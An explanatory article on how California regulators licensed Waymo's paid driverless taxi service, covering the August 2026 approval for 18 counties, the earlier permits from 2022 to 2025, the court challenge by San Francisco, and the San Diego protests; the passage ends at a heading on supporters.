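# Waymo's August 2026 permission to carry paying riders in Sacramento, San Diego and more of California

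## How California licenses a driverless taxi

On August 14, 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state agency that licenses companies carrying passengers for money, allowed Waymo to charge for rides in driverless cars in 18 counties. The approval added Sacramento and San Diego to Waymo's territory and expanded it around San Francisco and Los Angeles. Most Californians live in those 18 counties, but the CPUC's five commissioners did not vote on the approval. A branch manager on the agency's staff signed it, in the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), and it took effect the same day. Staff could approve the expansion because California splits the licensing of driverless taxis between two agencies, and because earlier decisions had already settled most of the issues people wanted to dispute.

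### Waymo and its cars

Waymo started in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and is now a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet. Its robotaxis carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, and riders order them through an app, as with Uber. Electrek's *Waymo wins California approval to expand robotaxis across 18 counties* put the fleet at roughly 3,000 vehicles, with more than 20 million trips completed and a service area that had passed 1,400 square miles across 11 cities in May 2026. The August approval covers two electric models, an ordinary Jaguar I-Pace SUV fitted with Waymo's equipment and the Ojai, a newer van that the Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds for robotaxi service.

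Each car carries cameras, radar and lidar, which times the return of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional picture of the street. The car's software compares that picture with a detailed map Waymo made in advance. It identifies nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians, predicts where each will be a few seconds later, and chooses a path and speed. It repeats these steps many times a second.

Waymo's cars are Level 4 on the driving automation scale used by SAE International, an engineering body. Nobody has to be ready to take over as long as the car stays within its operational design domain, which is the set of places, road types, speeds, weather and hours in which a company has designed its system to run and has permission to run it. This domain matters at every stage of licensing. Waymo's domain in 2026 was broad, and the only weather it excluded was widespread snow or ice.

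People still help with the driving remotely. When the software cannot work out how to proceed, for instance at a half-closed construction site, it can query Waymo's remote assistance staff, who look at the camera images and send back an answer or a suggested route. The software continues to steer and brake. Other employees, called rider support agents, talk with passengers through the car's speakers or by phone. The CPUC's 2025 *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Establish Polices, Processes, and Rules*, which opened its current review of the rules, noted that a remote operator able to drive the car must meet the same CPUC rules as any driver, while the agency had no specific rules for support agents.

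If neither the software nor remote assistance can get the car going again, it must reach what engineers and regulators call a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. Ideally, the car pulls over to the curb. If it can't reach a curb or shoulder, it might stop in the lane, which may be safest for the riders but delays the vehicles behind and can put them at risk.

### Who decides what

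Section 38750 of the California Vehicle Code gives the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) authority to decide whether driverless cars may use public roads. To move from testing to regular service, a manufacturer applies to the DMV for a deployment permit. The application must state the cars' operational design domain, meaning the places and conditions in which they are designed to drive themselves. The DMV issues the permit only if the application is complete and the department is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death. To expand its territory later, the company must file an amended application and get approval before sending cars into the new area.

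The DMV can also narrow a permit it has granted, and its April 2026 regulations made targeted restrictions easier to impose. In November it barred Waymo from state freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

The CPUC's power over robotaxis comes from much older law about hired cars. The Public Utilities Code defines a charter-party carrier as anyone who transports people by motor vehicle for compensation, which includes a robotaxi company. Legally, Waymo is closest to a limousine operator with extra rules. It is not a taxi company, which local or regional agencies would regulate, or a "transportation network company", the separate category California created for Uber and Lyft.

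The CPUC licenses carriers and oversees the passenger service, including how riders find the right car, whom they can contact during a ride, and whether the company may charge them. It leaves the quality of the driving to the DMV. Some problems involve both agencies. For example, a robotaxi that stalls during a citywide blackout blocks the road and strands anyone inside. In 2026, CPUC staff questioned Waymo about the riders but treated the blocked road as the DMV's responsibility.

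A company needs the DMV's permit before the CPUC will consider its application, and if the DMV suspends that permit, the CPUC's permission lapses automatically. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its California service this way in October 2023.

### Four permits, and Tesla's absence from them

The CPUC has four classes of permit for autonomous vehicles. In 2018 it created two pilot classes for companies that wanted to carry the public for free. In 2020 it allowed companies to charge fares through its *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service*, known as the Deployment Decision, which it amended in 2021.

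| CPUC permit | Safety driver in the car | Fares | Shared rides | DMV permit it rests on | Passenger Safety Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered pilot | Yes | No | No | Testing | No |
| Driverless pilot | No | No | No | Testing | Yes |
| Drivered deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deployment | No |
| Driverless deployment | No | Yes | Yes | Deployment | Yes |

A safety driver is a trained person in the driver's seat who can take over. "Shared rides" here means that strangers who booked separately travel in one car, and a company needs specific approval to offer them without a driver. The CPUC's list of permit holders, *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued*, shows Waymo in all four classes. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has only the two pilot permits, so it cannot charge riders.

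Tesla does not appear, although it advertises a "Robotaxi" service around San Francisco. Those cars have a human driver, who uses the company's Full Self-Driving software. In March 2026 Pat Tsen, a deputy executive director of the CPUC, said that "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" and that it holds a charter-party permit, the kind a limousine company gets. An earlier Electrek report (2026) dates that permit to March 2025.

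The classification depends on who is responsible for watching the road. Software that needs constant human supervision is Level 2 on the SAE scale, and California's definition of an autonomous vehicle begins at Level 3. A company running Level 2 cars therefore neither needs nor can get a DMV autonomous vehicle permit for them. Without that permit, it is not in any of the CPUC's four classes and does not have to file the quarterly safety reports required of Waymo and Zoox.

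On December 5, 2026, Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026) still described Tesla's ride-hailing in the state as a standard charter-party service with a human driver in every car. NDTV's *Elon Musk's California Robotaxi Plan Faces Roadblock* reported that Tesla held only the DMV's entry-level permit, which allows testing with a person in the driver's seat, and had not applied for any further permit. A company must log 50,000 miles before it can apply to test without a person in that seat, and Reuters' *Tesla Not Logging Miles Needed to Secure California Permit* (2026) found that Tesla had logged none in California in 2025, for the sixth year in a row.

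Waymo launched its robotaxis in San Antonio, Texas, on November 9, 2026, and had more than 1,500 autonomous vehicles registered in the state that month, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). Kara Kockelman, a civil engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told the station that permissive state rules were one reason Waymo and Tesla had started offering rides in Austin.

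### What a Passenger Safety Plan has to cover

Driverless deployment, the permit Waymo was enlarging in August 2026, requires insurance, the DMV's deployment permit and a Passenger Safety Plan. The plan is the document that CPUC staff actually review when a robotaxi company expands. Under the Deployment Decision it must describe how the company will:

- minimize the risks to passengers in a car with no driver;
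- minimize the risks of driverless shared rides, including assault and harassment, if it wants to offer them;
- respond to unsafe situations inside or outside the car, such as a hostile person;
- teach passengers about the technology, the ride and the safety procedures;
- make sure customers can safely identify the car they ordered, get in and get out;
- let passengers contact the company during the ride and give them a timely and complete answer;
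- collect, answer and keep passengers' comments and complaints;
- make all these measures work for every passenger, including people with limited mobility, impaired vision or other disabilities.

For each item, a company must describe its policies and procedures, but it does not have to show that it meets a numerical standard, such as agents answering within 30 seconds. In 2025 the CPUC was still asking interested parties whether it should set minimum staffing or response times for remote agents.

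The list also omits firefighters and police, although driving into emergency scenes is one of the better-known ways robotaxis fail. In the CPUC's *Draft Resolution TL-19150* (2024), on an earlier Waymo expansion, staff acknowledged that the Deployment Decision did not specifically require companies to address first responders, and described the DMV as the better place to handle the subject. Waymo's plan nevertheless discussed first responders.

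The CPUC's review of the safety plan is narrow. Staff check whether the plan is complete and reasonably fits the proposed service. None of the eight items requires the company's crash record.

### Advice letters, and why a bigger map needs one

Companies submit these plans by advice letter, a written request that the CPUC can decide without a hearing. Advice letters come from the regulation of gas, electricity and telephone companies, where they avoid a full proceeding over routine changes. General Order 96-B, the CPUC's rulebook for advice letters, sorts them into tiers, two of which matter most for robotaxis.

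A company first applies for driverless deployment with a Tier 3 letter. Staff collect comments on it, draft a resolution and collect comments again, and then the commissioners vote. The company requests later changes with Tier 2 letters, which staff can approve on their own. The justification is that the commissioners have already made the policy choice, so staff need only check "as a technical matter" whether the request falls within it. Critics doubt that a service in a whole new region is a technical matter. The CPUC has answered that anyone who wants different requirements should ask for them in a rulemaking, where they would apply to every company.

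The Deployment Decision requires a Tier 2 letter for changes that would "materially affect the approaches" in the safety plan, but it doesn't define "materially" or say that a larger service area needs a letter. The commissioners clarified this in June 2022, when they approved Cruise's first driverless deployment permit. They said Cruise would have to file an updated plan if it wanted to change its hours, geography, road types, speeds or weather conditions. CPUC staff have since handled Waymo's expansions the same way, so Waymo sends the CPUC a new plan each time the DMV enlarges the operational design domain.

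Staff have also doubted this requirement. In the 2025 order, the CPUC noted that a larger territory does not necessarily change much in the plan, and that Waymo's plan for adding Los Angeles differed only slightly from the original for San Francisco. That seems right, since riders reach a support agent the same way in both cities. The CPUC's review of an expansion, which is the review that draws the protests, can therefore concern a plan that has barely changed. The agency has kept the requirement under discussion, but the text Commissioner Matthew Baker proposed in September 2026 for the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026) left map changes in Tier 2.

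Staff approval is not guaranteed even in Tier 2. When Cruise asked in December 2022 for a much larger area and longer hours, the request went to the commissioners because of its size and the controversy around it.

### One expansion from start to finish

If Waymo wanted to sell driverless rides in Fresno, which is outside the 18 counties, it could start by testing with safety drivers at the wheel, because the DMV's permit for that kind of testing is valid statewide. Waymo would use these drives to map the streets and gain experience with local traffic.

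Waymo would then file an amended application asking the DMV to add Fresno to its operational design domain. It probably would not need to make a separate request for the Central Valley's winter fog, since the domain already includes fog. Once the DMV approved the change, the cars could drive in Fresno with the front seats empty, but Waymo still could not sell rides there.

To get this approval, Waymo would revise its Passenger Safety Plan and send it to CPUC staff as a Tier 2 advice letter, with copies to everyone on the agency's mailing lists for transportation cases. Anyone, including taxi associations, disability groups and individual residents, would have 20 days to submit support or a protest. A protest must be based on grounds listed in General Order 96-B, which do not include disagreement with the policy. Waymo could reply to any responses.

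Staff would check the plan against the Deployment Decision and the new territory. They could ask for more information or "suspend" the letter. Suspension gives staff more time and does not affect the service a company already runs, according to the CPUC's status page for advice letters. If the plan passed, staff would issue a letter of approval and Waymo could start charging for rides in Fresno, except at the airport, which would also have to agree. Anyone who had protested would have 10 days to ask the commissioners to review the decision for legal error, and the approval would stay in force in the meantime.

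Fresno's city council has no vote anywhere in this sequence. It could file a protest, on the same terms as the taxi association.

The CPUC's review time varies a good deal. Staff approved Waymo's 2024 expansion 42 days after the company filed its letter, the 2025 expansion after 54 days, and the one that added Sacramento and San Diego after 198 days.

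## Waymo's earlier California permits and the failed challenges to them, 2022 to 2025

Before 2026, Waymo asked the CPUC three times for permission to charge for driverless rides: first in San Francisco, then in Los Angeles and on the Peninsula south of San Francisco, then in San José. Local governments fought the first two requests, and San Francisco took its case to a state appeals court. The local governments lost each time, mostly for the same reason. By the time Waymo applied to add San Diego and Sacramento, these rulings had left objectors with very few arguments.

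### San Francisco asks for limits

Waymo filed its first advice letter on December 12, 2022, asking the CPUC to let it charge for rides without a safety driver. A month earlier, the DMV had approved its driverless cars for all of San Francisco, day and night, with no cap on their number. While the CPUC considered the letter, Waymo could carry passengers across the city without a safety driver if the ride was free, and could charge them if a safety driver was in the car.

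The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) runs the city's transit and manages its streets. In its *Protest of Waymo LLC Tier 3 Advice Letter (0001)* (2023), the agency and two other local bodies said they would support paid service under conditions, and did not ask the CPUC to refuse. They praised Waymo for consulting the city, but objected to the CPUC approving service on every street, at every hour and with any number of cars all at once.

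Their main worry was driverless cars that stopped in traffic and blocked lanes for minutes or hours. People had been calling 911 about such stops since late May 2022, and most of the cars belonged to Cruise. The city could not tell whether Waymo's cars were better or had just driven fewer miles, because the CPUC collected no data on these stops.

The agencies wanted Waymo to stay out of the downtown core and off the streets during weekday rush hours until it had run a substantial paid service for several months without seriously disrupting traffic or transit. They wanted the fleet to grow in steps, such as 100, 200 and then 400 cars, and they wanted the performance data published. They also seem to have expected the CPUC to say that an advice letter was the wrong place for such conditions, because they asked it, in that case, to write new rules before deciding on Waymo.

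The Los Angeles Department of Transportation and the California Transit Association raised similar concerns. Thirty-eight other organizations and politicians wrote in support, including the American Council of the Blind, Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the Golden Gate Restaurant Association.

Complaints about Waymo then rose, showing that the problem was no longer confined to Cruise. The SFMTA's *San Francisco Comments on the Draft Resolution* (2023) listed 5 reported incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars in January 2023, 10 in February, 34 in March and 30 in April. On January 13 a Waymo drove into a construction site and stopped just short of an open trench where city employees were working. On April 25 another blocked a fire truck. These figures cannot establish that the cars were getting worse, because Waymo was expanding its driverless operations in those months and the reports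 came only from people who noticed a problem and complained.

Three days before the commissioners voted, Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson testified that firefighters had filed 55 written reports of driverless cars, from either company, interfering with emergency work, according to the SFMTA's *San Francisco's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19144* (2023). Cars had blocked fire stations, obstructed the route to emergencies and hit or nearly hit firefighters or their equipment. Waymo testified that it had needed to send people to retrieve a car 58 times and that each case took 10 minutes on average to resolve, while Nicholson said a fire can double in size in one minute.

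### Why the CPUC approved Waymo anyway

On August 10, 2023, the CPUC voted 3 to 1 to approve Waymo's paid driverless service, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) recorded. The fifth commissioner was absent. Waymo could now charge for rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour, with no limit on its fleet.

The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) explains why staff decided that San Francisco's protest was not legally a protest and treated it as a "response", the category for general comments. Under General Order 96-B, a protest cannot reopen an earlier CPUC order or rest purely on policy objections. The Deployment Decision of 2020 had set no timetable for growth, fleet limits or minimum level of performance, so asking for any of these meant asking the CPUC to change that decision, which it would not do in a case about one company's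 permit.

The CPUC agreed with some of the city's points. It called unplanned stops hazardous, especially near San Francisco's light rail crossings, and admitted that its reporting rules might not give it enough information. But it said the city's incident reports, which it called "anecdotes," were not "a sufficiently robust set of facts" to change the outcome. It also refused to narrow the hours or territory the DMV had approved. San Francisco had argued that the CPUC could allow less than the DMV had approved, but not more. The CPUC noted in the same resolution that it could modify any permit it issued, so it appears to have had the power to set narrower limits and chosen not to.

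The two sides also disagreed about crashes. San Francisco calculated that Waymo's cars had injury crashes more often than average human drivers. As far as the CPUC could tell, the city based this on two crashes over about 1.9 million miles, or roughly 105 per 100 million miles. Removing one crash would halve the rate. Both crashes happened with a safety driver aboard. In one, another driver hit a stopped Waymo from behind and left. In the other, Waymo said its car made no contact with anything. The city had also compared urban driving with a national average that includes rural roads.

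The CPUC was right that this was too little evidence for a crash rate. It was also too little to show that Waymo was safer than human drivers. Commissioner John Reynolds hoped the technology would make roads safer, but said in a CPUC (2023) press release that "we do not yet have the data" to make the comparison. Waymo did not have to prove a crash rate to get its permit, so the lack of data hurt only the objectors. Some existing information was also hard to get. The Los Angeles Times (2023) reported that in 2021, after someone requested Waymo's crash records, the DMV invited the company to seek a court order blocking their full release.

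The CPUC suggested that cities worried about bad driving could enforce traffic law. San Francisco had already told the commission that, under California law at the time, police could not cite a driverless car for a moving violation.

Cruise won a parallel approval the same day, which let it charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours. Previously it could charge only in parts of the city between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. On August 16 the city asked the CPUC to put both approvals on hold, as the San Francisco City Attorney announced in *San Francisco seeks reprieve from CPUC decision allowing unfettered autonomous vehicle expansion* (2023). Waymo's approval stayed in force, but Cruise's lasted only until its suspension that October.

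### San Francisco goes to court

San Francisco asked the CPUC to rehear the Waymo case on September 11, 2023. It argued that the advice letter process had not produced an adequate record of evidence, and that the CPUC had failed in its duty to protect the public under the Passenger Charter-Party Carriers' Act, the state law on hired cars. It also argued that the California Environmental Quality Act required the CPUC to study how large numbers of robotaxis would affect the city before allowing them.

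San Francisco had cited a useful precedent for the first argument in its comments that May. In 2011 the CPUC had withdrawn its approval of a power line in Ventura County, partly because the resolution approving it did not discuss fire risk. The CPUC acknowledged then that its informal way of gathering information for advice letters had hindered the creation of a proper record. Robotaxis blocking fire trucks seem at least as serious an issue, but the CPUC had discussed the blocked streets and emergency crews in Waymo's case before deciding that they could not change the result.

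San Francisco asked for an environmental review before the expansion. The CPUC maintained that the effects of a first deployment were too speculative to study, and that the deployment would produce the data needed for any later review.

The CPUC refused a rehearing on November 8, after revising what it had said about environmental review. On December 11 the city petitioned the First District of the California Court of Appeal. Under state law, the city's environmental claims went separately to the California Supreme Court, where they were still pending in October 2024.

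At the appeals court hearing on November 19, 2024, the city argued that the CPUC had abused its discretion by imposing no requirements on Waymo despite serious hazards. It told the judges, "There are no guardrails" (Atkins, 2024, *SF Urges Calif. Panel To Rethink Waymo City Approval*).

Abuse of discretion is a hard test for a challenger to meet. The court asks whether the agency stayed within its legal powers, followed its own rules and had a reasonable basis for its decision, not whether the court would have made the same choice. The CPUC had written the rules for these permits itself, in the Deployment Decision, so the main question was whether Waymo's application met them.

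Three justices ruled for the CPUC on January 14, 2025, in *City and County of San Francisco v. Public Utilities Commission*, 108 Cal.App.5th 22. According to Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*, the court found that Waymo's application satisfied the Deployment Decision and that it had no basis for concluding that the CPUC had exceeded its authority. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo's San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court's Safety Nod* (2025) reported that the justices cited evidence of Waymo's good safety record and, much as the CPUC had, rejected the city's crash rate as an "extrapolated number" from limited data.

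The ruling confirmed that the CPUC could approve Waymo without extra conditions, but not that San Francisco's conditions were a bad idea. A court applying the same test might well have upheld a 100-car cap on the fleet if the commissioners had imposed one and Waymo had sued.

### Los Angeles and the Peninsula

Waymo sought to expand its service before the court ruled. On January 11, 2024, the DMV added parts of the Los Angeles area and more of the Peninsula to Waymo's operational design domain. Eight days later, Waymo sent the CPUC its second advice letter. This one was Tier 2, so CPUC staff could decide it.

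In February CPUC staff suspended the letter. Some news outlets treated this as a setback, but SFist's *Waymo Gets State Approval for Los Angeles and SF Peninsula Expansion* (2024) described the suspension as standard. Staff approved the expansion about a week later, on March 1.

Five parties had protested: San Mateo County, the city of South San Francisco, Los Angeles's transportation department, San Francisco's county transportation authority, and the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance. South San Francisco asked for more public notice and a chance to give evidence, but took no position on the expansion itself. San Mateo County complained that Waymo had never spoken to its leaders, then acknowledged that Waymo had met three county supervisors and the county executive. Los Angeles wanted the CPUC to wait for SB 915, a state bill that would have given cities more control over robotaxis.

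CPUC staff received 81 letters of support and five protests. In the *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0002* (2024), staff found that none of the protests stated valid grounds. General Order 96-B lists six grounds for a protest, and by the CPUC's account, the objectors relied on five of them. The CPUC's answers below come from the March disposition letter and the draft of the resolution that later confirmed it.

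| Ground for a protest | What objectors argued | The CPUC's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo did not properly serve or announce the letter | The taxi drivers said it had no cover sheet | Staff may reject a letter for this but need not, and this one contained the relevant information |
| Approval would break a law or CPUC order | San Francisco's transportation authority said state law required environmental review | The cars would use existing roads, so the law required no review |
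| The letter has material errors or omissions | The taxi drivers said the safety plan did not deal adequately with emergency crews | The Deployment Decision does not require the plan to cover them |
| The request needs a formal hearing or does not suit an advice letter | All five objectors made some version of this argument | The Deployment Decision prescribes an advice letter, and nobody identified a disputed fact about the safety plan |
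| The request is unjust, unreasonable or discriminatory | Los Angeles said the CPUC should first require better data and more local oversight | This would reopen the Deployment Decision |

The unused ground is that the same request is already pending in a formal CPUC proceeding.

The answer about hearings probably mattered most. The objectors disputed many facts, including how Waymo's cars behaved around fire engines. Staff considered these irrelevant because they only had to decide whether the updated safety plan met the Deployment Decision's requirements. A fact about the cars could justify a hearing only if it was relevant to that question, and few were.

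Four of the five objectors asked the commissioners to review the approval. The commissioners confirmed it on June 20, 2024, in Resolution TL-19150. Staff had made the approval effective on the day they issued it in March, and it stayed in effect during the review, although TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxi rollout overcomes regulatory roadblocks* said that opposition had held it up until the commissioners confirmed it. SB 915 stalled at about the same time. San Mateo County supervisor David Canepa told Government Technology that both outcomes were disappointing.

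Los Angeles and San Mateo County then asked for a rehearing. Los Angeles argued that the CPUC needed a new proceeding on the safety of Waymo's expansion, and that it should have waited for San Francisco's lawsuit and a federal investigation of Waymo. The CPUC's *Order Denying Rehearing of Resolution TL-19150* (2024), which all five commissioners signed in October, rejected each point. No court had told the CPUC to stop, and neither the federal safety agency nor the DMV had withdrawn Waymo's permission to drive. The commissioners said a new proceeding was unnecessary because the Deployment Decision applied throughout California and they did not have to consider safety again for each locality. They also refused San Mateo County's request, but revised the resolution to address some of the issues the county had raised.

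This part of the order mattered most for the cities that came later. After October 2024, San Diego could not get a new safety proceeding by arguing that its streets differ from San Francisco's or that it has its own trolley system.

### San José, where nobody objected

The third expansion drew no protests. The DMV approved more of the Bay Area, including San José, on March 17, 2025, and Waymo filed its advice letter nine days later. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0003* (2025) lists 23 supporting responses, including one from San José's mayor, Matt Mahan, and says local supporters were looking ahead to the crowds for the 2026 Super Bowl and World Cup. CPUC staff approved the expansion on May 19.

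Some opponents may have stayed silent because they had given up, as the appeals court had ruled against San Francisco only two months before Waymo filed. But the silence may also have had other causes. The largest city in the new territory wanted the service, and San Mateo County, which had fought the previous expansion, already had robotaxis.

### Where can new evidence go?

After these cases, the CPUC had a settled way of handling objections. It left objections about how the cars drive to the DMV. It left to rulemakings any objections about what a safety plan should contain, what data companies should publish or how much power cities should have. In a permit case, it considered only whether the company's plan was complete and reasonable under the existing rules.

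A decent argument for this is that a company that has met the published conditions should not face new ones because one city is unhappy, and that its competitors should have to meet the same conditions. Arguing about the whole policy again every time Waymo adds a county would also be wasteful.

The objectors replied that no stage of the process would consider their evidence. San Francisco had contested the policy when the CPUC first made it. SFMTA and the county transportation authority (SFCTA) challenged the Deployment Decision itself in their *Application for Rehearing of Decision 20-11-046*. But no driverless cars were operating on the city's streets then, so the city had no evidence of blocked fire trucks. Once it had such evidence, CPUC staff called its protest an attempt to reopen the 2020 decision. A rehearing would not help, because the CPUC grants one only for legal error and will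 not reweigh evidence. The appeals court deferred to the CPUC's judgment.

The remaining option was rulemaking. The CPUC had begun work on new data requirements in May 2023, eleven weeks before it approved Waymo, and SFMTA and SFCTA (2023) made their arguments in that process. But the CPUC kept approving expansions under the old rules while it worked on new ones. San Francisco called this order of events "backwards".

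In 2023, the CPUC said that any new rules would apply to Waymo's existing permit as soon as it adopted them, and that it could suspend or revoke the permit in the meantime, so an early approval did not lock in the old rules. But this only helps if the new rules arrive reasonably soon, and I think the objectors had the stronger argument about timing. When the CPUC approved the 18-county expansion on August 14, 2026, it relied on the same 2020 Deployment Decision (CPUC, 2026). It issued the first proposed decision in its current rulemaking three weeks later.

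## The wider map, the application and the protests, November 2025 to February 2026

On November 21, 2025, the DMV expanded the area where Waymo's cars may drive without a person at the wheel to include San Diego and Sacramento. It also approved Waymo's new van, the Ojai, throughout the larger area. Waymo still needed the CPUC's permission to charge for rides in the new places, and it applied on January 28, 2026.

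Waymo applied 68 days after the DMV's approval, compared with nine days or fewer in both earlier expansions. During those 68 days, a power failure in San Francisco left Waymo cars stopped in the streets, and San Diego's transit board voted to protest an application that Waymo had not yet filed.

### The territory before and after

In a later letter to CPUC staff, Waymo (2026) named some of the cities it was adding.

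| Region | Already covered | Some of the places added |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | San Francisco, San José and parts of the Peninsula | Oakland, Berkeley, Alameda, Walnut Creek, Antioch, Corte Madera, Napa, Santa Rosa, Half Moon Bay |
| Sacramento area | Nothing | Sacramento, Vacaville, Vallejo |
| Los Angeles area and Orange County | Parts of the Los Angeles area | Long Beach, Santa Clarita, Thousand Oaks, Anaheim, Irvine |
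| San Diego area | Nothing | San Diego, Chula Vista |

Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026) listed the 18 counties in the combined territory. Twelve are in the north: the nine Bay Area counties (San Francisco, San Mateo, Santa Clara, Alameda, Contra Costa, Solano, Napa, Sonoma and Marin), plus Santa Cruz, Yolo and Sacramento. The other six are Los Angeles, Orange, Riverside, San Bernardino, San Diego and Ventura.

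Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*, described the southern part as everything from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. Waymo itself wrote only of "additional portions" of Northern and Southern California, so the listing of a county does not mean that the cars can use every road in it.

Waymo announced its plans for San Diego in the same month as the DMV's approval. It announced Sacramento only in February 2026, after applying to the CPUC.

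### What Waymo asked for

Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) is a four-page letter with the DMV's approval, two maps and a 35-page Passenger Safety Plan attached. Waymo formally asked CPUC staff to approve the updated plan "in connection with" a map the DMV had already approved, not to approve the map itself. Approval of the plan would allow Waymo to charge riders in the new territory.

Waymo told the CPUC that it was providing more than 450,000 paid driverless rides a week across California, Arizona, Georgia and Texas, and that it had completed more than 10 million trips in California. It said in a footnote that its cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That comparison covered surface streets, although the permit also covers freeways.

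The operational design domain that Waymo attached excludes very little beyond roads with widespread snow or ice. The cars may drive at any hour on freeways, highways, city streets and rural roads, whatever the speed limit, and in parking lots and driveways. They may also drive in all rain and fog, and Waymo says its software tends to slow the cars as either gets heavier. Waymo kept all these terms from the domain the DMV had approved in March 2025 and changed only the map. As a result, the DMV opened San Diego's freeways and side streets to the cars on the same day.

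Waymo also kept the right to operate within tighter limits than the DMV set. It can change these limits for some or all of its cars at any time, for example by keeping them out of certain neighborhoods, away from certain road features or off the road in certain weather. It says it completes a "thorough validation process" before it runs cars without safety drivers in a new area, and it plans to expand in increments.

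In 2023 San Francisco had asked the CPUC to impose limits of this kind. Under Waymo's version the company sets the limits itself, so it could keep its cars away from a trolley crossing at rush hour and send them back the next day without asking the city or the CPUC.

### A safety plan with modest changes

Most of Waymo's additions to the Passenger Safety Plan were conveniences. Riders can change their pickup or dropoff point during the trip, and a "Pull ahead" button moves the car a little further if it has stopped in an awkward spot. They can honk the horn from the app to find the car, but Waymo limits how often they can do this to avoid disturbing neighbors. A new prompt on the car's screen lets riders report an urgent need for help, and support agents can now order a replacement robotaxi when a trip fails. Waymo also deleted a section on health protocols.

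The changes concerning emergencies mattered more for San Diego. Waymo described a team that runs exercises to prepare for events affecting many riders or cars at once, and said it had trained more than 11,500 first responders in California. It also said it was "exploring ways" to coordinate more closely with local emergency managers, but named no agency and gave no date.

Some of the plan's most useful details concern what happens when a car gets stuck:

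- Remote assistance staff can help the car turn around in several moves or get past an obstruction.
- They can play messages through outside speakers, such as a request that the driver behind back up.
- Police can reach Waymo by scanning a code on the window, and Waymo's agents can authorize them to switch the car to manual mode and drive it away.
- If none of this works, Waymo sends its own roadside crew or a tow truck.

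Remote staff normally only advise the software, but Waymo disclosed in a footnote that in very limited circumstances they can move a car themselves, at very low speed and over a very short distance, for instance from a freeway lane onto the shoulder.

Waymo said agents typically answer riders' calls and chats within 60 seconds, a figure that describes its usual performance and does not bind it.

For a rider, the Ojai (pronounced "oh-hi") differs from the Jaguar mainly in how the door opens. The Jaguar unlocks and releases its door handle when the rider approaches or taps the app, while the Ojai activates a button. Both cars show the rider's initials on the roof, greet the rider by name and have the same help features, and Waymo said its safety procedures were generally the same in both. Waymo had previously called the Ojai van the Zeekr, after its manufacturer. The application also covered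 Ojai rides in Waymo's existing territory, so its outcome would affect riders in San Francisco and Los Angeles too.

Riders who need a wheelchair-accessible vehicle still get a conventional van with a human driver. They can order one through Waymo's app, but only in some service areas. Waymo said it was working to expand this service.

### San Diego objects

The San Diego Metropolitan Transit System (MTS) runs the region's buses and trolleys and regulates taxis and other hired vehicles for 10 cities. Robotaxis therefore affected it both as a user of the streets and as the regulator of their competitors.

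The MTS taxi committee acted first. In November 2025, it asked the MTS board to file protests with both state agencies and to press the governor and legislature for local control, according to OB Rag's *Roadblocks Mount to Waymo Coming to San Diego* (2025). The committee's chair, city councilmember Sean Elo-Rivera, was most worried about people who support their families by driving.

KPBS's *MTS board opposes expansion of Waymo in San Diego* (2026) reported that the board voted 12 to 1 on January 15, 2026, to oppose expansion "without local regulation or oversight". That position leaves room for robotaxis under local rules, and Elo-Rivera denied being against the technology. The board also backed an outright ban at San Diego's airport.

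The board resolved to protest to the DMV, which regulates how and where the cars drive, but the DMV had already approved San Diego nearly eight weeks earlier, in November. The remaining agency to protest to was the CPUC, which does not evaluate how the cars drive.

In San Diego, Mayor Todd Gloria welcomed Waymo, saying that services like it could make transportation more accessible and sustainable. Mikhail Hussein, president of the United Taxi Workers of San Diego, called driverless cars unfair competition and wanted a public debate before they arrived.

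In MTS's protest, according to the CPUC's summary, chief executive Sharon Cooney argued that stalled Waymos could block streets or trolley tracks and disrupt buses, trolleys and paratransit, the separate service for people whose disabilities keep them off ordinary transit. Cooney also argued that Waymo would hurt the taxi industry and that cities and counties should have a say in whether robotaxis come at all.

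The argument about tracks was the strongest. A bus can sometimes steer around a stopped car, but a trolley cannot, so one stalled robotaxi can hold up a whole line. MTS could also point to a real case, the San Francisco power failure in December. Waymo's plan did address rail. The company's maps include light rail tracks and crossings, its engineers designed the cars to avoid stopping on tracks even in slow traffic, and it tests some crossings individually. But MTS was worried about cars that had stopped working, and these measures mostly concern cars that are working normally.

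The taxi committee filed its own protest, asking the CPUC to reject the application. It argued that robotaxis would cost drivers their jobs, hurt small operators and threaten the long-term survival of San Diego's taxis. It also complained that taxis answer to local and regional regulators while companies such as Uber face less oversight. It said that adding an "autonomous TNC service", meaning a driverless version of Uber, would widen that gap.

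CPUC staff later pointed out in a footnote that the committee had put Waymo in the wrong legal category, but this hardly weakens the complaint. MTS can set rules for taxis in San Diego but not for Waymo, whichever state category Waymo belongs to. Lighter rules for taxis could fix this as easily as heavier ones for Waymo, and CPUC staff could provide neither by rejecting a safety plan.

None of the other local governments or agencies in the new territory protested, including Oakland, Berkeley, Long Beach, Sacramento and the counties around them. In 2024, by contrast, objectors from San Francisco and Los Angeles filed protests over a smaller expansion.

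### Who wrote in support

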